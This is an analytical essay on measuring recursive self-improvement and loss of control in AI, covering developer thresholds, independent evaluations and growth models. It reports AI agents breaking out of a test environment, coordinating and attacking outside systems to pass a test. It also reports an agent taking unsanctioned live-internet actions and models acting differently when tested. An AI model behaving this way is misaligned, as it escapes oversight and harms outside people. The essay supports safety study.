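# Measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control in AI: why there are no agreed methods yet

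## What the two risks are and what an agreed method would need

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain control. For decades people speculated about both. By the autumn of 2026 companies were publishing figures about recursive self-improvement, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had spent eleven weeks with internal data from one of them, Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Researchers still dispute how to interpret that number, and nobody has an accepted method for producing a similar one for loss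 of control.

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. An evaluation is a test of a model, under stated conditions, to learn what it can do (its capability) or what it tends to do when it has the chance (its propensity). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator must act, for instance by tightening security or holding back a release.

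### Recursive self-improvement and loss of control

The classic statement of recursive self-improvement is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far exceeds the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would be better at it than people are. Since people had managed to design the machine, it could presumably design something better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, but his argument establishes only one round of improvement. An explosion also requires that each new machine find the next improvement no harder, relative to its abilities, than its predecessor did, and the definition does not guarantee that. Good also began with a machine that already outclasses people at everything, whereas today's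 systems outclass them at some tasks and fail at others. His argument does not establish how far short of ultraintelligence the process could start.

The word "recursive" comes from mathematics and computing, where a recursive function takes its own output as its next input. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, described the AI version as people asking a current system to build a better one, then asking that "child" to build a child of its own, and so on. He added that somebody has to define "better", and that people might ask each new system to refine the definition. This makes the process harder to measure.

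A complete loop would need AI to do every job in AI development, including theory, coding, the engineering that scales up a small model, the search for training data, and the safety checks. Partial loops already exist, and *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, describes one. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) speed up the training of Nanochat, a small chatbot that he had already spent months tuning. A week later, the agent had cut training time by 18%, from just over two hours to one hour and 39 minutes, through adjustments that Karpathy thought unoriginal but had missed. The loop was only partial because Nanochat did not then take over the agent's job.

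Humans can lose control of an AI system that is neither conscious nor malicious. According to Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), the system needs only to split a goal into tasks, draw on outside resources and adjust to feedback. It may then pursue an objective that conflicts with human values because its makers specified the goal incompletely, set weak constraints or failed to foresee a strategy that worked. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes a 2026 incident with some of these features. Agents from a group of more than 1,200 broke out of a frontier developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems. They were trying to pass a test that they would otherwise have failed, and the developer noticed only after one of the targets had begun to track the attack. Whether this counts as loss of control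 depends on the definition, because definitions differ on how severe and lasting the loss must be.

### Why people discuss the two together

One reason is that faster development leaves less time for safety checks. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports estimates from interviews with AI researchers that automating their work would make progress two to twenty times as fast. If a developer finishes a new model every six months and a thorough safety check takes two, tripling the pace of development without speeding up the check would mean that each check ends just as the next model is ready. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes the problem as cumulative, since each model arrives sooner than the last and leaves less time to verify it before it starts work on its successor. AI might also shorten the checks. OpenAI has argued that an automated AI researcher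 can also do safety research, but concedes that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*.

The other reason is that the systems doing the development are the ones people must keep under control. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that research agents inside a developer have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems. An agent with faulty aims could do the same, and according to National Law Review, one developer has warned that such faults could compound with each generation.

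Good saw the difficulty. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. But he called it the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. That condition is uncomfortable because it makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation. Shorter quotations of the passage omit the condition, though an excerpt on Bookmate from a later book includes it.

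Some writers think the two risks are linked too closely. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, agrees that people should never let AI direct the development of its successors without practical oversight. But it describes this as a relatively narrow risk and objects to policies that treat all use of AI in AI research as suspect. If that is right, a developer could double its speed without losing any control. That is a good reason to measure the two risks separately and not to use a high reading on one as a measure of the other.

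### Five parts of an agreed method

A developer, an evaluator and a government could agree on the size of either risk only if they shared five things. The first is a definition, so that they all mean the same event. The second is a quantity that someone can measure, and the third is a procedure that another team could repeat with a similar result. The fourth is a threshold tied to an action, so that it is clear what should follow from a measurement. The fifth is a check by someone independent of the developer.

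Independence matters because the developer holds most of the data and has incentives both to overstate and to understate self-improvement. Evidence of rapid self-improvement may please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public in the month that METR published, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But it may also commit the company to new safeguards or invite regulation.

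### A risk that evaluators can stage and count

Cyberattack by AI is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test how far a model can carry out an attack on its own. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview try the attack ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

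AISI could then run the same exercise on newer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The version AISI tested in April had never completed that network.

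Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are independent, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88% (exact 95% intervals), so luck could explain some of the apparent doubling. The average number of steps is probably a steadier measure, since it uses the partial progress in every attempt. Still, readers can calculate the uncertainty in the success rates from the published counts.

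The exercise supplies most of the five parts. Success means taking over a particular network, the quantity measured is the number of steps, the procedure fixes the network and the budget, and the tester is not the developer. The threshold is missing, because AISI does not say how many steps would require anyone to act. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the exercise, since *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces its own set of simulated networks, describes The Last Ones as a measurement study rather than an open benchmark.

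AISI also could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The latest models succeed almost every time on the longest of these tasks, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, and without that cap AISI cannot calculate a figure. It is now building harder tests with active defences.

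### Why nobody can stage the other two in the same way

A simulated attack works as a test because it is short, the network is artificial and the testers can start again. A runaway research loop would span several generations of models and use much of a frontier developer's computing power. A full trial, if it succeeded, would produce the very systems whose arrival the testers were trying to predict. They also couldn't repeat the trial or compare it with an otherwise identical developer that did the same research without AI.

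Evaluators can stage parts of the self-improvement loop, such as Karpathy's week with Nanochat, but they must then argue that the results tell us about the whole loop. Eryk Salvaggio doubts that such arguments are sound. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio observes that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong, and that developers train models on this same kind of task. Models may make real progress on these tasks without improving in the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

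The obstacle to measuring loss of control is closer to a matter of logic. A test requires that the testers can stop the system, but if they can stop it, they have not lost control of it. Loss of control also depends largely on propensity, meaning what a system does when nobody has asked for it. AISI measured capability instead when it told Mythos Preview to attack and recorded how far it got. Propensity is hard to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests can also fail to contain the system. In 10 of the 122 runs of another challenge, AISI found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

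### Which parts exist in late 2026

At least one developer has tied a threshold for recursive self-improvement to an action. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. The company disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of such progress, according to Hyperdimensional. METR provides a limited independent check. It accepts donations but is not paid by the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

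Candidate quantities include the rate of progress and the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic puts at 26% for itself, but developers do not report them systematically. There is also no repeatable procedure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so a second team could not redo the estimate from what remains. A shared definition is missing as well. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out to answer the still-open question of how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement.

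Loss of control has no shared definition or agreed unit, and assessors give their findings as judgements in words. There are early versions of a procedure and an independent check, but both depend on the companies' cooperation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set the goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a first project showed that assessors can examine a whole company periodically, which METR considers more promising than examining a single model at its release. No threshold for loss of control is as concrete as Anthropic's two-years-in-one threshold. Acting after control is lost might be too late, so a threshold would have to be based on an earlier sign, and developers and evaluators have not agreed on which one.

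## Deciding what counts as recursive self-improvement

AI companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do for it to count as recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times reported that some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others require AI to do the whole job by itself. The broad definition includes existing practice, since developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, according to John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the narrow version, in which AI does all the work. Elon Musk's account of his company xAI falls between the two. He said that each Grok model builds its successor with less and less human involvement, but that the process was not yet fully automated.

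One article can use both meanings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to signs Anthropic said it was already seeing that AI was helping to speed up AI research. It then quoted Jack Clark, who heads the company's research institute. Clark thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 people could tell a system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously". A reader who confused the two would wrongly conclude that Clark's forecast had already come true.

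Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". The word "full" implies that there is also a partial kind, which the law might permit, so someone would have to define the boundary between the two.

### What improves, and how closed the loop is

A 2026 survey of 1,250 papers splits the disagreement into two questions. The first is what the system improves, which may be its behaviour while in use, its policy (the learned rule for choosing what to do, which changes only in training), the evaluator that scores its work, or the research process itself. The second is how closed the loop is, on a scale from a person taking part in each round to no person at all.

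The answers can vary independently. For example, a chatbot may reread and correct its own answer without human help, which closes the loop, but the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on systems that improve their own methods of improvement, adds that such self-correction achieves little unless an outside signal shows the model where it went wrong. The survey classifies this kind of self-correction as bounded self-refinement, which is already used in industry and levels off. It reserves the term recursive self-improvement for open-ended loops. Those loops still face limits on computing power, contact with outside evidence, and how long a system can learn from its own output before quality or variety collapses.

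The evaluator has its own category because, in a line Salvaggio quotes from the survey, "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A program that checks a mathematical proof is among the strongest signals, and a model's assessment of its own work is the weakest. Across the surveyed papers, systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement. Choosing a research direction is especially hard to hand over, partly because it is hard to check whether a direction succeeded. A better signal might solve that problem, but somebody must also decide what is worth checking, and ranking signals doesn't help with that decision.

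*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a whole research operation, including its human researchers, as one system. It defines "operational closure" as the fraction of AI's potential boost to research that gets through to later research. A developer whose staff check and adopt AI's contributions within the hour could score high even with people at every step, while a fully autonomous system whose ideas wait months for computing time would score low. Counting the people in a loop may therefore be the wrong way to judge how closed it is.

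### Weak recursion, strong recursion and routine development

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can "autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". Ball thinks this has never happened, even with humans, who pass on knowledge to their children but do not design their children's brains. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the big AI developers and almost none of strong recursion. He notes that METR's finding about Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying.

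The distinction between weak and strong recursion is clear at the extremes, but most disputed cases fall in between. A system that plans a research programme but needs a manager's signature before each experiment is not strongly recursive, yet calling it weakly recursive puts it in the same class as the blacksmith's hammer. The distinction also does not show how fast AI will improve. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year or so than any yet seen, so the label "weak" gives little indication of how much time is left for safety checks. The distinction is more useful for deciding who is in charge, which is what Ball wants the law to address.

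Jackson leads the work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, which is trying to define recursive self-improvement by asking which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The project began in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as partner, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (IST, 2026). Defining the term this way usefully ties it to an action from the start, but people who disagree about which safeguards are worthwhile will then disagree about the definition too.

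The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes the new phase as one in which AI systems are "capable of self-modification and improvement". Self-modification is narrower than helping to build a later model. When Claude writes code for the next Claude, it doesn't change itself. The next Claude is a separate model with newly trained weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Salvaggio raises the same point when he asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to, given that today's agents are many copies running on the same training.

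### Three cases

In the first case, a model writes training code for its successor, and engineers read and accept the code. In the second, an agent rewrites the prompts, tools and control program around its model, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the third, a system chooses its own research directions and trains the model that replaces it, without anyone approving the steps.

| Definition | Approved code | Self-made tools | Unsupervised successor |
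|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI contribution to model development | Yes | Only if the tools later help to build a model | Yes |
| The survey's two axes | Research process, person in the loop | Behaviour in use, loop closed or nearly so | Research process, loop closed |
| Ball | Weak recursion | Weak recursion | Strong recursion |
| "Self-modification and improvement", read literally | No | Yes | Only if the successor counts as the same system |
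| Full autonomy, as Clark describes it | No | No | Yes |

Whether AI-written code that people approve counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how much control the approval gives them. Ball wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", but none of these definitions includes a test for that. If engineers approve 99 of every 100 changes without reading them, their approval is a formality. A developer could report how often reviewers reject or rewrite AI's code, which would at least give some indication of how much control they exercise.

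Agents that make their own tools are the oddest case, because the broadest definition may exclude them even though they fit a literal reading of "self-modification". Researchers have built many such agents. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the procedure that proposes and tests the changes is almost always a fixed program, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". Whether that is recursive depends on how strictly the word is defined. Better tools help an agent make the next ones, but the gains may stop once the fixed procedure can find no more useful changes. The case still matters for regulation, because a rule that applied only to training new models would not cover these agents.

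Nearly everyone would count an AI system that builds its successor without human supervision as recursive self-improvement. But the definitions set no minimum scale, so a system that took a month to train a slightly better toy chatbot would qualify, as would one that replaced a frontier developer's whole staff.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A safety policy needs a threshold that people can apply, so developers have had to choose one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two tests for automated research, either of which is enough to cross its threshold. Anthropic's models meet the substitution test if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration test requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the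 rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, that the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, and that the trend looks likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training rises by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer doubles its rate when it achieves an 81-fold rise in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

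Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, and extending its example shows why. If algorithms and computing power each normally improve 3-fold in a year, the combined rise is 9-fold. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, algorithms would improve 9-fold and computing power 3-fold, for a combined 27-fold rise, which is one and a half times the normal rate (27 = 9^1.5). Doubling the overall rate would mean an 81-fold rise (81 = 9^2). If computing power kept tripling, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three normal years' worth of progress.

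The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Suppose the fastest observed rate is 9-fold progress a year, a chip shortage would now cut progress to 3-fold, and AI restores it to 9-fold. Two 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain, so AI has doubled the expected rate, but progress has only matched the fastest observed rate and Anthropic has not met the threshold. Now suppose a surge in chip spending would produce 81-fold progress in a year without AI. This doubles the fastest observed rate but only matches the expected rate, so again Anthropic has not met the threshold.

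None of the three cases above would meet the acceleration test by itself, because the test depends on how much progress speeds up. Even an unsupervised successor would fail if progress continued at its old pace, and approved code could pass if it sped up the whole company enough.

Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have safety policies that cover AI-driven improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy describes the risk as people misusing models that can speed up AI progress, which could let them obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

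### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Version 2.0 added one in October 2024. In March 2025, version 2.1 split it into two, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

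Version 3.0 followed that month, with a threshold based on whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified progress in April. In May, METR (2026) criticised the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the argument did not account for the possibility that research might speed up substantially at an earlier stage.

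The July revision addressed a harder case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that a company in this position has not crossed the threshold, because the forces holding progress back might continue to cancel out AI's help. That is a defensible reading of "acceleration", but it means a developer could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold, and then speed up abruptly when the chip shortage, or whatever else was slowing it, ended.

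Version 3.4 also dropped the years 2018 to 2024 from the baseline. Outsiders can look up what happened between two dates, but to find the last period without "significant" AI contributions, they must first decide when those contributions became significant. Thickstun's remark about years of AI-written code suggests that they would not agree.

The consequences of crossing the line have softened over the same period. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite replaced that trigger with more flexible responses, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises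 to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic has yet to match them. It remains free to pause at other times.

The other measures are more definite. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of Claude's behavioural tendencies. It has already finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

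One of these consequences is a full outside review, which Anthropic requires when a significantly redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. But the acceleration test measures a company's pace, and a company can meet it based on models that it only expects to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold on that basis, a day after judging that its newest released model had not. It is unclear from the wording of the requirement whether such a declaration makes the review compulsory.

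### Whether the term is too loose to test

One objection is that the term itself is imprecise. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) cites Gizmodo's coverage of Anthropic's share sale, which described recursive self-improvement as a phrase inherited from rationalist internet forums, not a defined technical threshold. Salvaggio traces its popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a "seed AI" setting off an explosion of capability. If nobody can say what counts as recursive self-improvement, no measurement can show whether it is happening.

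One can reply that a threshold can be exact even if the term "recursive self-improvement" is vague. A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit works without a definition of dangerous driving. Anthropic's acceleration test does not use the term, and two teams could agree that a year's progress was 81-fold against a baseline of 9 while disagreeing about what to call it.

The reply seems logically right, but Anthropic's test is less exact than a speed limit. Its factor of two is precise, but "aggregate capabilities", "plausible" and "substantially" are open to interpretation. Revising the threshold also means returning to the loose term it was meant to replace. To decide whether steady progress should count, Anthropic had to consider the threshold's purpose, which it said was to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", something that had "proven difficult to operationalize". An exact threshold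 therefore helps people agree on whether it has been met, but they still need some shared idea of the danger to agree that it is set in the right place.

Anthropic has since adopted a rule that doesn't require measuring progress. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. An outsider with access to the company's usage logs could check compliance from the dates, without a baseline or an estimate of how much of the progress was due to AI. But they would still need a list of the uses that count as improving later models. For example, someone would have to decide whether the company breaks its rule when an engineer asks the new model on its third day to fix a bug in some training code, then reads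 and approves the fix.

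## Working out whether the feedback would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps speeding up. Suppose a coding assistant doubles the output of every researcher at a company. Progress doubles too, but if the resulting discoveries make the next assistant only a little better, the next speedup will be smaller. The pace may even fall as the easy ideas run out. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement makes AI so much better at research that the next one comes sooner, even if the company adds no researchers or chips.

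The difference matters for Anthropic's acceleration test, which depends partly on whether the trend is likely to lead to greater acceleration. To judge that, a company needs a theory of when acceleration sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI improves, which is the gap in Good's argument.

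### Deriving the condition

The derivation starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If better methods cut that compute to a third, A triples. Ȧ is the increase in A per unit of time, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of A, and progress accelerates when that rate rises.

An elasticity, written ε(Y, X), is the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1% and nothing else changes. If only people do research and their number is fixed, a 1% rise in A increases the growth rate Ȧ/A only if Ȧ rises by more than 1%, so acceleration requires ε(Ȧ, A) > 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Old discoveries help researchers make new ones but also leave fewer easy ones to find, so these industries need more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

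Now let AI help with the research, and call its capability C. A 1% rise in A raises C by ε(C, A) per cent, and each 1% rise in C raises Ȧ by ε(Ȧ, C) per cent. The effect that runs through AI is the product of the two. Adding it to the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

If the direct effect is 0.4, for example, the effect through AI must be more than 0.6 for growth to accelerate. A grows at a constant rate when the total is exactly 1, and its growth slows when the total is lower, unless outside inputs increase.

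To connect the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues add research effort, R, which combines human researchers, AI agents and the compute used for experiments. Capability now affects Ȧ by way of R, so ε(Ȧ, C) becomes ε(Ȧ, R) × ε(R, C). Subtracting ε(Ȧ, A) from both sides and then dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ, A) leaves a product of three terms:

ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The fraction at the front is the return to research. When A has been growing steadily, this return equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. The second term is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

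### A worked example, with and without a compute limit

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines a special case in which AI already does all the research on AI software and the stock of chips is fixed. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The last two terms of the condition then multiply to 1, and whether it holds depends only on the return to research. Eth and Davidson define this return, r, as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

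By that definition, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers doing the work, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so each takes about 19% more.

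If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take a little over three years at r = 1.2 and more than twelve years at r = 0.8. The difference is small at first and grows with each doubling.

Now suppose that research also needs compute for experiments, and that monthly research input is proportional to the square root of AI labour times the square root of experimental compute. If compute is held fixed, doubling efficiency still doubles AI labour but raises research input by only about 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, which is 26% longer at r = 1.2. The loop would sustain itself only if r were above 2. If compute instead tripled every year, efficiency growth would settle at a steady rate of roughly fivefold a year.

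In the most restrictive case, research needs AI labour and compute in fixed proportions and there is already too little compute, so adding AI researchers does not speed up research. Each doubling then takes 78% longer than the last.

| Case | Time for each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, no compute limit | 0.89 | 6.0, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 |
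| r = 0.8, no compute limit | 1.19 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 |
| r = 1.2, labour and fixed compute count equally | 1.26 | 6.0, 7.6, 9.5, 12.0, 15.1 |
| r = 1.2, fixed proportions and fixed compute | 1.78 | 6.0, 10.7, 19.0, 33.9, 60.5 |

### Whether compute would stop the loop

Eth and Davidson have a good reply to the last two rows, which is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling efficiency halves the compute needed for every useful experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, and each doubling again takes 11% less time than the one before.

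The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments come to need less compute or have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson concede that if the leading model were a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers might not learn much from experiments on something the size of GPT-3. But they also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and use methods that need little compute, such as better prompting.

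Past progress does not settle the matter, because compute was growing fast at the same time. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to research effort may be due to extra chips. Experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

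There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly large models. One study found that they raised training efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either T or algorithmic quality, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. After that, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but capability would not rise until the developer got more compute.

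But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small models, as academic laboratories already do. Fixed compute might then slow the feedback loop for a while and redirect it, but not stop it.

An earlier study, which shared two authors with the paper, used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily researchers and experimental compute can replace each other, but its results were inconclusive. A company could measure this by giving teams random amounts of each, but that would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The fixed-proportions case is probably too pessimistic,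 since researchers have some choice over which experiments to run, but without such data nobody knows how much that choice helps.

### The reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev derived a similar condition differently in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defined an analog of the reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to describe how many new infections each case causes: R_AI = χa/σ. Here a is the potential boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, χ is the operational closure already described (the fraction of that boost that is realized), and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R_AI is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

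If capability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the two conditions are equivalent. The hardening rate σ corresponds to 1 − ε(Ȧ, A), and the realised boost χa corresponds to the effect that runs through AI, ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A). For example, if the direct effect is 0.4 and the effect through AI is 0.75, the sum in the first condition is 1.15 and the reproduction number is 0.75/(1 − 0.4) = 1.25, so both are above 1.

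Burtsev adds the delay between an improvement and the better successor it helps produce. The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. If a cycle takes half a year and R_AI is 1.25, an improvement's effect can grow by a factor of at most 1.56 (1.25 × 1.25) a year, however much the developer spends on research. At that rate, a 1% lead would take about five years to become a 10% lead. A developer could therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing. It could also progress very fast without crossing the threshold, because hiring more people speeds up research but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change R_AI.

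The reproduction number can also be above 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. If two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8, and each company's improvements add 0.3 to the other's, the number for the pair is 1.1. If companies do learn this much from each other, testing one company at a time would miss the self-sustaining loop. But Burtsev notes that nobody has direct estimates of the model's main quantities, and his simulations illustrate mechanisms rather than forecast dates.

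### How far an acceleration could go

Taken literally, the first row of the table has doubling times that shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. After about 45 doublings, each would take less than a day. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that each system must design, train and test the next, so the time for one trip around this loop, which he calls the generation time, cannot shrink to zero. If the generation time has a minimum, no amount of improvement per trip can produce infinite growth in a finite time. Growth may accelerate for a while and then, if each trip improves AI by a fixed proportion, settle at a faster but constant rate.

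A constant rate of progress may still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

The elasticities can also change as research proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, which could cause a temporary growth spurt. Suppose two steps of training each take half the compute. Reducing the first step's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, but any further gains would have to come from the second step. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

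Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop that accelerates only in narrow abilities. AI might become better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including the design of more efficient algorithms, while abilities that need scarce data or good judgement advanced no faster than before. Algorithmic efficiency would then pass the test with little effect on the wider economy. In a broader loop, better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone, but chips take time to buy and install.

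### How close the loop is now

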